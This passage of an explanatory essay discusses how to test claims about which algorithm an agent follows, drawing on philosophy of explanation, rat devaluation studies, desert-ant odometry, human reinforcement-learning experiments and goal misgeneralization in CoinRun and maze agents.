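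Suppose we look at the three exceptions and notice that the goal was close to the junction in all of them. "Go to the corner unless the goal is close" is then a reasonable new hypothesis. But we used these 20 mazes to form it, so we have to test it on new ones.

### Choosing a baseline

A coin flip is a weak baseline. A stronger one for the same experiment would always predict the moves the agent made most often in training. Since the agent learned in mazes where success lay up and to the right, this baseline might also predict 17 of the 20 turns correctly. The corner rule would then do no better than this baseline, although it would still beat the coin and the goal rule. We would have good evidence that the agent isn't going to the goal, but no evidence yet that it is going to a corner rather than just moving up and to the right.

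The right baseline depends on what else, besides the attributed algorithm, could produce a good score. For claims about a network's insides, one option is a network with the same design and random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 film-review sentences to the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could still tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance, though the model had learned nothing. Beating the random network rules out some false discoveries, but Méloux and colleagues consider it a very low bar. They want researchers to test an explanation against rival accounts of what the network computes.

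Some explanation methods produce separate scores for each prediction, which have to be smoothed into curves before they can be added up. The smoothing alone might explain why these methods predict well, so Selbæk and Hammer included a control that applied the same smoothing directly to the model's own outputs, without any explanation. The control predicted worse than every explanation method. They also damaged explanations on purpose to see which common quality measures would detect the damage. Two of the measures, complexity and sparseness, rated the damaged versions as better, which is a reason to score predictions instead. However, their unseen data came from the same datasets as the data used for the explanations, so they tested new samples but not the new kinds of data that the prediction criterion requires.

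The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition about language models that solve olympiad mathematics, comes closer on this point. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and a type of change to it, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. Mathematicians wrote out the solution steps as short programs so that the organisers can generate as many variants as they like, and the 30 test problems stay secret. In early trials with one model, a classifier that used the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and one that used signals of the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The margins of error are about 7 and 10 points respectively, so the activation classifier may have done barely better than guessing.

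An entrant could win this competition without attributing any algorithm, because a classifier may detect that a model will fail even if nobody knows how the model works. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found internal patterns that predict a network's behaviour but do not cause it. Such a classifier is a demanding baseline. If it predicts as well as an attributed algorithm, the algorithm may still be easier to use and understand, but it adds no information about what the model will do.

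Méloux and colleagues offer a general scheme that covers most of these cases. They treat an explanation as a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that answers questions about the system on its behalf. A researcher chooses a range of questions with a weight for each, a class of admissible surrogates, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is then its expected error,

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))],

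where C is the system, q is a question drawn according to the weights, q(C) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. Which questions to ask depends on one's purposes. Once someone has fixed all three choices, though, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest risk. If several incompatible ones tie for lowest, those choices cannot settle which is right, and the researcher needs more discriminating questions or a narrower class of explanations.

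The prediction criterion is one instance of this scheme. It counts only questions about novel perturbations, allows only algorithms simpler than the agent, and measures error by the probability the algorithm assigned to what happened. It also adds a comparison with a baseline, because an explanation can have the lowest risk in its class and still predict worse than a coin flip.

### Why a copy of the network does not count

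If the agent has no random element, a copy of its network would make all the same turns in the 20 mazes. A predictor that relied on the copy could be certain every time and would gain 20 bits over the coin, the maximum possible. It would do as well in any other maze and under any internal intervention. Judged by predictions alone, the copy is the best possible account of the agent, but it explains nothing about how the agent chooses.

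Woodward's theory faces the same difficulty. If explanations are better the more "what if" questions they answer, then the most detailed description should always be the best. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that by this standard the high-level explanations of other sciences can never be better than those of physics. Some philosophers accept something close to that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober thinks that extra detail never spoils an explanation and at worst makes it explain too much.

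One reply is that details can stop mattering once we know the right summary. To predict how a gas will behave, we usually need only its temperature and pressure, and details about individual molecules add almost nothing. Similarly, the corner rule implies that the goal's position is irrelevant, although the three exceptions in the invented example count somewhat against this. The copy doesn't imply that the position is irrelevant. We could discover this by running the copy in many mazes and looking for what its choices have in common, but then we would be studying the copy just as we had been studying the agent.

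Another reply concerns how much work a prediction takes. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, patterns on this grid can form a general-purpose computer, so the grid can play chess. Anyone can predict such a grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but this means updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Somebody who realises that the grid is playing chess can instead look for White's best move and be right much of the time. Dennett accepts that the cell-by-cell prediction is more accurate, but the chess description is valuable because it takes far less work and is only a little less accurate.

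The algorithm must therefore be simpler than the agent, though there is no exact threshold for how much simpler. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, which suggests a limit for explanations that people are meant to work through in their heads. A longer algorithm that has to be run on a computer may still be far simpler than a network with millions of weights. The copy remains useful as an upper limit on prediction. The corner rule captured about 7.5 of the 20 bits available, so much of the agent's behaviour at the junctions is still unexplained.

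### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

An attribution is informative about the agent, within its scope, only if it would pass the test. It doesn't have to pass to be true, since the forward pass is a true account of every network. An attribution can also be informative before anyone runs the experiments, which are how we find out whether it is.

Geiger and colleagues' position helps explain why the criterion is about information and not about what it takes to run an algorithm. They think a causal abstraction under some map would be about all we could ask for if we wanted to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one moment. But we almost always want more. We see a small part of what an agent does and want to know about the rest, and the tasks we care about are too open-ended for anyone to list their inputs. They add that we often want to know how the agent will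 behave after further training. An attribution to a fixed policy covers this only if its scope includes the agent's behaviour after that training, and justifying that scope would probably require knowing something about how the agent learns.

When people say that an agent "follows algorithm A", they sometimes mean a claim about its internals, and to support that claim the test has to include changes to those internals. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that accurate prediction does not by itself establish a mechanism that one can manipulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, proposes five dimensions for judging methods and recommends that a strong method do well on all of them.

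Attributions that meet the minimum can still be more or less informative, just as explanations can be deeper or shallower for Woodward. On his view, an account that answers no "what if" questions explains nothing. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground. From Newton's law of gravitation we can also work out how that speed would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body much further away, so it gives the deeper explanation. An attribution can likewise cover a wider or narrower range of changes, gain more or fewer bits per trial, and be more or less simple. These aims can conflict. "Go to the corner unless the goal is close" might gain more bits than "go to the corner", but it adds a condition and requires a decision about what "close" means. The criterion doesn't fix how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and it is hard to see how it could, since a person who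 wants a quick forecast and one who has to rule out rare accidents would weigh them differently.

### Unification, compression and mechanism

Some people think that a good explanation unifies many different things under one account, rather than mainly answering questions about new cases. The philosopher Brad Weslake, for example, argues that a high-level explanation can be deeper because it would apply to more possible systems, including some that the laws of physics rule out. On this view, the rule "it heads for the place where the reward used to be" would explain our agent better if it also fitted many other agents.

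Woodward's side replies that covering more systems tells us nothing more about any one of them. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law of gases gives a statement that covers both falling bodies and gases but does not improve our understanding of the pressure in a particular flask. A unifier could fairly answer that a rule found in a thousand agents is a better first guess for the next agent than a rule invented for it alone. That is a good reason to test the rule on the next agent, but under the prediction criterion it would count in the rule's favour only once the predictions came out right.

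A second alternative is to equate explanation with compression. Dennett considers frames of 900 dots in which alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots form bars, with various amounts of random noise. One can describe a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows so long that describing the bars no longer gives a shorter description.

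Dennett also connects patterns with prediction. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both make money, and Jones says "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke" in defence of the simpler pattern.

Compression and the score in the maze example are closely related. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record an event to which it gave probability p. With the corner rule, we could record the 20 turns in about 12.5 bits, compared with 20 bits with the coin and 56.9 with the goal rule. The corner rule's gain is exactly the number of bits it saves. A full count would also include the bits needed to state the rule. "Go to the corner" takes 128 bits in ordinary text, and at this rate it would take over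 340 mazes to save that many bits. The prediction test doesn't count these bits because the rule was fixed before the data came in, although it does require the rule to be simple.

The two views differ on which data should count. Suppose we add a million mazes of the training kind to our 20, and the agent turned towards the goal's corner in each of the million. Over the whole record, the goal rule now saves nearly 848,000 bits compared with the coin, and its loss of 37 bits in the unusual mazes hardly shows. "It goes to the goal" is a real pattern in this record and predicts the agent's behaviour well in ordinary mazes. A defender of compression can say that this is the result we should want, because the rule summarises nearly everything the agent does well. But the corner rule summarises the million mazes equally well, and people who say "it goes to the goal" usually mean something that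 the other 20 contradict. If someone means only the summary, the two sides agree, but that person should say that the claim doesn't cover mazes where the goal has been moved.

Dennett raises a harder problem for the criterion. Jones and Brown might interpret the same person, Ella, differently and predict her behaviour about equally well overall, yet disagree on important occasions, even on whether she will commit suicide. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can work out how to improve from these results. Dennett thinks that in such a case there may be no deeper fact that settles which interpretation is correct. Both would count as informative under the criterion. We would also have reason to look for further changes that separate them, but there may be none on which one interpretation consistently predicts better.

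A third view is that explaining an agent means finding the mechanism that produces its behaviour. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held this view about beliefs. Fodor thought the order we see in people's actions must come from structures in the brain that have the same order, partly hidden by noise. Dennett disagrees, and to illustrate why, he produces barred frames in a second way, by repeatedly sharpening blurred bars. The results look much like bars with noise on top, but more of their edges are one dot out of place. Dennett argues that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both simply as bars. However, someone who wanted to know what would happen if the sharpening stopped early would have to account for it.

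Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology often require an explanation to show in detail how a result is produced. A randomised trial can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how. Carl Craver regards even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules involved. By this standard, the corner rule, like the drug trial, does not show how the result is produced, however many bits it gains.

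Kästner and Crook want the same kind of understanding for neural networks, partly because they expect it to yield predictions in unfamiliar situations. Their main case is a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds curves out of lines and simpler features, a computation that involves about 50,000 parameters. They then set the weights of an artificial version by hand according to their account, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test of the account. A badly mistaken account seems unlikely to have led to a working replica, but two circuits can produce similar responses through different mechanisms. The replica is therefore strong evidence about the mechanism only when combined with what the researchers had already learned from the original's weights.

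To a mechanist, a rule that predicts well without describing the mechanism is unreliable, because nobody knows when it will stop working. The criterion's defenders can agree that knowing the mechanism is often the best way to get good predictions, but ask how anyone could tell they had found it except by predicting the result of some intervention and checking. Méloux and colleagues, who take the pragmatic side, deny that a network has a single correct explanation independent of anyone's purposes. The two sides still disagree about accounts that give the same predictions for every possible change to the environment and to the network's internals. A mechanist can maintain that at most one of these accounts is true, but the prediction criterion cannot distinguish them, so under it the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

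## How has the test been used on animals and people?

Experimental psychologists have used tests of this kind since at least 1981. They asked, for example, whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or just because pressing has produced food before. The rat would press during training in either case, so they had to change the conditions to find out.

### Making the food unpleasant

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method, in which rats ate sucrose pellets and then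 received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, Adams and Dickinson returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and counted the presses.

Suppose a rat follows a stored-habit algorithm. It keeps a score for pressing, which rises when pressing brings something good and falls when it doesn't. The rat did not press while it was learning to dislike the food, so the score has not changed, and both groups should press equally often. Now suppose the rat follows a consequence-evaluating algorithm instead, and separately stores that pressing brings this food and how good the food is. When the food becomes unpleasant, the rat can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile, even though it has never pressed and received food it disliked. Rats averse to the earned food should then press less than the controls.

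The lever must deliver no food during the test. A few unpleasant pellets would soon lower the stored score too, and the two algorithms would then predict much the same behaviour. The control group is needed because illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the lever's food. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. A later check confirmed that the control rats disliked the free food about as strongly as the other rats disliked the earned food.

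Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they had come to dislike, as the stored-habit algorithm predicts. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports the same loss of sensitivity, and also that rats with damage to one part of the frontal cortex were insensitive to the food's value even after limited training. If the algorithm changes with practice, an attribution that was right after a week may be wrong after a month. The daily record would show little sign of the change, because both well-trained and briefly trained rats press the lever in ordinary sessions.

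*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that a lengthy series of studies found that long training makes behaviour habitual, but there are exceptions. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after drinking some beforehand. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi and colleagues, 2017), rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. The general rule that behaviour starts goal-directed and later becomes habitual is therefore too simple, though the test can still show whether a particular rat is goal-directed at a particular stage.

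### When the change does not take

The result of a devaluation test also depends on whether the food has lost its value for the animal. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, one bout of illness after sucrose reduced lever pressing only if the rats had tasted sucrose again before the test. On their account, the illness leaves the rat ready to find sucrose disgusting, but the rat learns this only by tasting it again. A rat that keeps pressing might therefore know that the lever brings sucrose but not yet know that it dislikes sucrose.

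Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again after it had made them ill. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the need for a second taste depended on how close an action was to the food, so they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. They made half the rats ill immediately and the rest six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sucrose. The next day, the first group performed less of the second action but no less of the first. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and tasting sucrose again reduced the first action without affecting the second. So even within one short routine, a single rule about evaluating consequences can predict both actions only if it includes when the rat updates the value that each action depends on.

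The same difficulty has complicated the search for habits in people. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while people with one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by longer training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, people learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist or the other. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. People who had practised 33 times with each warning signal were no more likely to keep responding for that wrist than people who had practised twice.

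Two further attempts to replicate Tricomi's result also failed. In both, most people changed their pressing very little after eating their fill, however long they had trained, and the researchers suggested that people form habits on this task within a day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Participants didn't have to eat the snacks during the test, so a person who was full might still have wanted to earn some for later, in which case the consequence-evaluating algorithm would also tell them to keep pressing.

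To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing and 36 adjusted less. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the devaluation. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as more appealing, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation was modest (0.32), but data from both replications of Tricomi's study showed the same kind of relationship.

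Longer training can produce habits in people under other conditions. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) used a phone game in which players paid a small fee to look for gold, which was worth real money. On one day the game announced that the player's warehouse was full, so any more gold would be worthless. They estimated from a statistical model that visits fell by about 88 per cent when the warehouse filled on day 3, and by 77 and 72 per cent in two groups whose warehouses filled on day 10. However, a separate score of how much each person adjusted showed no difference between short and long training. Time to think may also matter. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, extra practice biased people towards the old response when they answered within about a second, but the effect largely disappeared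 when they took two and a half to three seconds.

### Changing the rewards or changing the route

A rat can pass the devaluation test without planning. It might store a summary of where its actions usually lead and combine it with the current value of each destination. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed a test to distinguish this possibility from two better-known ones.

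- **Model-free** algorithms store the total reward that has usually followed each state or action, without recording what the reward was or where it came from. The stored-habit algorithm is an example.
- **Model-based** algorithms store what each state leads to and what reward each state gives, and work through the steps when they have to choose. This is what researchers in this field mean by planning.
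- **Successor representation** algorithms store how often each later state has tended to follow the present one, and store the rewards separately.

In the last case, the value of a state s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′, R(s′) is the reward in s′, and M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less.

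Suppose that room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which has a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has a reward of 1. We ignore the discount for later visits. Everyone who has learned this prefers to start in room 1. We then let people start only in rooms 3 and 4, and make one of two changes. In reward revaluation, rooms 5 and 6 swap rewards. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Either change makes room 2 the better starting point. Before people return to room 1 or room 2, we ask them which of the two they prefer to start in.

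The model-free algorithm has had no new experience of rooms 1 and 2, so it still values them at 10 and 1. The model-based algorithm follows the new route or looks up the new payment, and values the rooms at 1 and 10 in both cases. The successor representation still records that room 1 eventually leads to room 5, because it updates that entry only by starting in room 1 again. If the payments have swapped, it still values room 1 correctly, because it looks up the new payment for room 5. If the routes have swapped, it values room 1 by a payment that room 1 no longer leads to.

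| Algorithm | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the payments swap | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1, so no change of preference | 10 and 1, so no change of preference |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10, so preference switches | 10 and 1, so no change of preference |
| Model-based | 1 and 10, so preference switches | 1 and 10, so preference switches |
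| People, as measured | Larger shift towards the better start | Smaller shift towards the better start |

The last row comes from Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, in which 58 people watched sequences of this kind in twenty games and rated the starting states. They shifted their preferences after either kind of change, but significantly more when the rewards changed than when the transitions did. In control games without a change, their preferences stayed about the same, so forgetting doesn't explain the shifts. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle and were again more sensitive to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

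None of the three algorithms predicts this pattern by itself. Momennejad and colleagues propose that people mix the successor representation with model-based planning, which would give a partial shift after the routes swap. People also took longest to answer in that condition, as we might expect if they do the extra work of planning mainly when their stored summary is out of date. Researchers had traditionally treated both changes as tests for model-based learning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, but Momennejad and colleagues compared the two and found a difference between them.

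A planner that learns routes more slowly than rewards could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it moves its beliefs 30 per cent of the way towards the truth each time it sees a new route. After three observations, it gives the new route a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and so values room 1 at about 4.1 and room 2 at about 6.9. It prefers room 2, but less strongly than if it had fully learned the change. If it moves 90 per cent of the way each time it sees a new payment, it learns the payments almost perfectly in three observations. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner with these learning rates as one of the rival explanations. In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, people took no longer to learn the new routes than the new rewards, which is some evidence against this explanation.

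### Ants on stilts

Desert ants (*Cataglyphis fortis*) wander in search of food over flat ground with few landmarks, then run straight home. To do this they must keep track of direction and distance. One idea dating from 1904 is that they measure distance by their steps. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006, *The Ant Odometer*) tested this idea by changing the length of the ants' legs.

The ants learned to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. The researchers caught them at the feeder, then glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They released the ants in a parallel channel and recorded where each one began pacing back and forth in search of the nest. An ant that takes as many steps home as it took on the way out should go too far on stilts and stop too early on stumps. Ants with normal legs searched at a median of 10.20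 metres, those on stilts at 15.30 and those on stumps at 5.75, with 25 ants in each condition.

The altered ants returned to their nest and, on a later day, walked to the feeder again. This time they made both journeys on the same legs, so the step hypothesis predicts that the error will disappear. The ants on stilts now searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25 metres, so the earlier errors can't have come just from damaged or awkward legs.

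The hypothesis was less accurate about the exact distances. In films of other ants, stilts lengthened the average stride by 13.9 per cent and stumps shortened it by 33.2 per cent. Applied to the normal distance of 10.20 metres, these figures give about 11.6 metres for stilts and 6.8 for stumps. The researchers' prediction, which allowed for differences in body size, was also significantly too short for the ants on stilts. These ants ran slightly slower than normal, at 0.29 metres per second against 0.31, perhaps because of the extra weight. When the researchers assumed instead that stilts would speed an ant up as much as stumps slowed it down, the prediction rose to 14.25 metres, close to the observed distance.

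They made this correction after seeing the result, so it had to be tested separately. A follow-up study, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), concluded that the ants' distance measure takes account of both stride length and walking speed. Step counting therefore predicts the direction of the errors, but an ant seems to do something closer to adding up estimated step lengths.

The experiment also tests a rival hypothesis, that ants measure how long they have been walking. At normal speed the outward trip takes about 32 seconds. In that time an ant on stumps, which averaged 0.14 metres per second, would cover about 4.5 metres, and an ant on stilts about 9.4. For stumps, the timing hypothesis is about as accurate as the simple step count. But it predicts that ants on stilts will stop slightly short of the nest, and they ran about five metres past it.

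Ants might also judge distance by how fast the ground appears to move beneath them. Wittlinger and colleagues thought this played little or no part, since ants still judged distances correctly in darkness or with the lower halves of their eyes covered. But *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes both this method and the use of steps as well established, and examines how they interact. The stilts experiment is good evidence that ants use their steps, but it doesn't show that they use nothing else.

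### Habits that look like planning

Devaluation usually gives one result per animal, after long training. Neuroscientists often want hundreds of choices from each subject, so many use the two-step task instead. The subject first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but on 30 per cent of trials each action leads to the other state. In each state the subject makes another choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time.

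The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in b and is rewarded. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because reward followed A. A planner knows that B leads to b more often than A does, so it becomes more likely to choose B. There is good evidence that people plan in this task when they know its structure in advance.

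Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that do no planning and found that some look like planners. One uses the last outcome as a signal for its next choice. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. The table shows which action each agent leans towards after choosing A.

| What happened after A | Model-free | Planner | Outcome as signal |
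|---|---|---|---|
| State a, reward | A | A | A |
| State a, no reward | B | B | B |
| State b, reward | A | B | B |
| State b, no reward | B | A | A |

The planner and the agent that uses outcomes as signals behave the same way in every row, although the latter never considers where A and B lead. We can tell them apart by looking at earlier trials, because the signal-user's choice depends only on the most recent trial, while the planner's also depends on several before it. This check works less well for another of Akam and colleagues' agents, which gradually infers which of the two states currently gives more reward and has a fixed choice for each answer. Its choices depend on earlier trials in nearly the same way as a planner's, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both algorithms to the full sequence of choices and seeing which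 gave it the higher probability, but that method requires someone to have thought of the second algorithm.

A slight change to the task can make even an ordinary model-free learner look like a planner. Planning brings almost no benefit in the original task, where simulated planners and model-free learners both earned a reward on about 56 per cent of trials. Researchers who work with animals therefore want a version in which planning earns more reward. Akam and colleagues made the transitions more reliable and the difference between good and bad states larger, which raised the planner's rate to 65 per cent and the model-free learner's to 59. But the standard analysis, which measures how each trial's events affect the next choice, then wrongly suggested that the model-free learner was planning. When this learner strongly favours an action, the action is usually correct, and correct actions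 more often produce a reward after a common transition. The learner then repeats the action largely because it already favoured it, but in the analysis the repetition appears to be an effect of the combination of reward and transition. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the error.

The two-step task meets the prediction criterion less well than the devaluation experiment does, because subjects encounter rare transitions throughout training and have plenty of time to learn a habit that deals with them. A rat in the devaluation experiment has never had the chance to learn how to respond to a lever whose food has become unpleasant.

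*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version that occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. A planner that has noticed the reversal responds to a reward in b by choosing A, while an agent with the fixed rule "reward in b, so choose B" makes the wrong choice. But because the reversals happen repeatedly, an agent could in principle learn to track them too. If it inferred both which state was giving rewards and which way the transitions ran, it would need only four stored choices to match the planner. An experimenter could distinguish the two by letting the subject discover elsewhere that a third state gives good rewards, and then making A lead to that state for the first time. Once both agents knew where A now led, the planner could use what it had learned about the third state, while the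 other agent would have no stored choice for this situation.

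## What did agents trained on generated game levels do when the levels changed?

Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels, so a high score could come from memorised button presses. Cobbe and colleagues instead used procedurally generated levels and measured how many an agent must train on before it does equally well on new ones. They trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, using either a small three-layer network or a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over five training runs.

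| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks failed on about a third of the new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, the IMPALA network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, so it was not just replaying memorised moves.

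But the coin was at the far right in every new level too, so testing agents on these levels could not distinguish "go to the coin" from "go right". That would require levels with the coin somewhere else.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues did this with Procgen, a suite of generated games that includes a version of CoinRun. They normally trained their agents on 100,000 levels, far more than the IMPALA network needed to close the gap in the table. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. An agent following the rule "go to the coin" would have gone there, but theirs generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

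The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the wrong place. If it had simply stopped working, it would also have missed the coin, and we would have learned only that "go to the coin" was wrong. Its competent play suggests that it follows some other rule. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

In the maze experiment, the mouse likewise went to the top-right corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Once the region was larger than a single square, going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese during training. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

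### A wall the agent could walk through

Running past the coin fits both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end of the level". The two rules produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, because a solid wall stops an agent that keeps moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one that was just moving right should carry on. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and in every one it went through and kept moving right.

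Langosco and colleagues had a good reason to consider that the agent might be seeking the wall. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help to determine which actions become more likely. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. Predicting that the actor would go where the critic's estimate was highest would have been wrong 114 times.

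If "move right" gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and "move to the wall" gives 0.1, the 114 episodes favour the first rule by about 361 bits. With no exceptions in 114 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that this agent would pass through such a wall at least 97.4 per cent of the time. All the episodes used the same change, so we can't infer much from either figure about other changes.

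The result is also less impressive when compared with a stronger baseline. The agent presumably spent most of its training pressing right, so a predictor that always names the most common training action would have been correct at the wall too. The agent also had no chance to learn to stop there, because the level ended when it touched the coin. "Move right" clearly beats the coin rule and the wall rule, but at the wall it makes the same prediction as the baseline.

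### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

Although this agent is often described as ignoring the coin, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible would. This was true even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. They calculated how often such a policy would collect the coin because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit it by accident.

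Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, suggested another explanation for a surplus of this kind. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50 per cent. Over that many levels, a 3.63-point difference is very unlikely to be chance. However, the crude program had no way of avoiding monsters or lava, so the trained agent may have collected more coins just by staying alive and not getting stuck. In one example, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin lies in plain view behind it.

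This explanation is plausible, but the crude program is a poor control because it differs from the trained agent in skill and possibly in whether it seeks coins. Armstrong and colleagues also note that Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and got quite different scores. We can't assume the same explanation covers both results.

A better control is to run the same agent with visible and invisible coins, so that its skill at avoiding monsters stays the same. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, did this when they replicated the experiment. They trained agents from ten random seeds and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, as the coin-blind rule predicts. But these agents learned through a different training algorithm and had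 a form of memory that Langosco and colleagues' agents lacked, so one group may have been slightly attracted to coins while the other was not.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also provides some indirect evidence. In its experiment, a CoinRun agent handed over to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain which action to take. If the misplaced coin had affected the agent's decisions, we might expect it to ask for help near the coin, but it rarely did. It asked most often at the far right wall, where training levels had always ended and it had no practice at what to do next.

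Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the game image, called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second, which received only activations from the agent's penultimate layer, called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They may be right, but coins in these levels were often on ledges, so the second program could do well without using information about coins even if the activations contained it. Trying to read the coin's position directly from the activations would be a more decisive test.

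All of these results are consistent with an agent that moves right, avoids hazards and is at most slightly attracted to the coin. Nobody has measured how strong that attraction is, if it exists.

### Yellow gems and red lines

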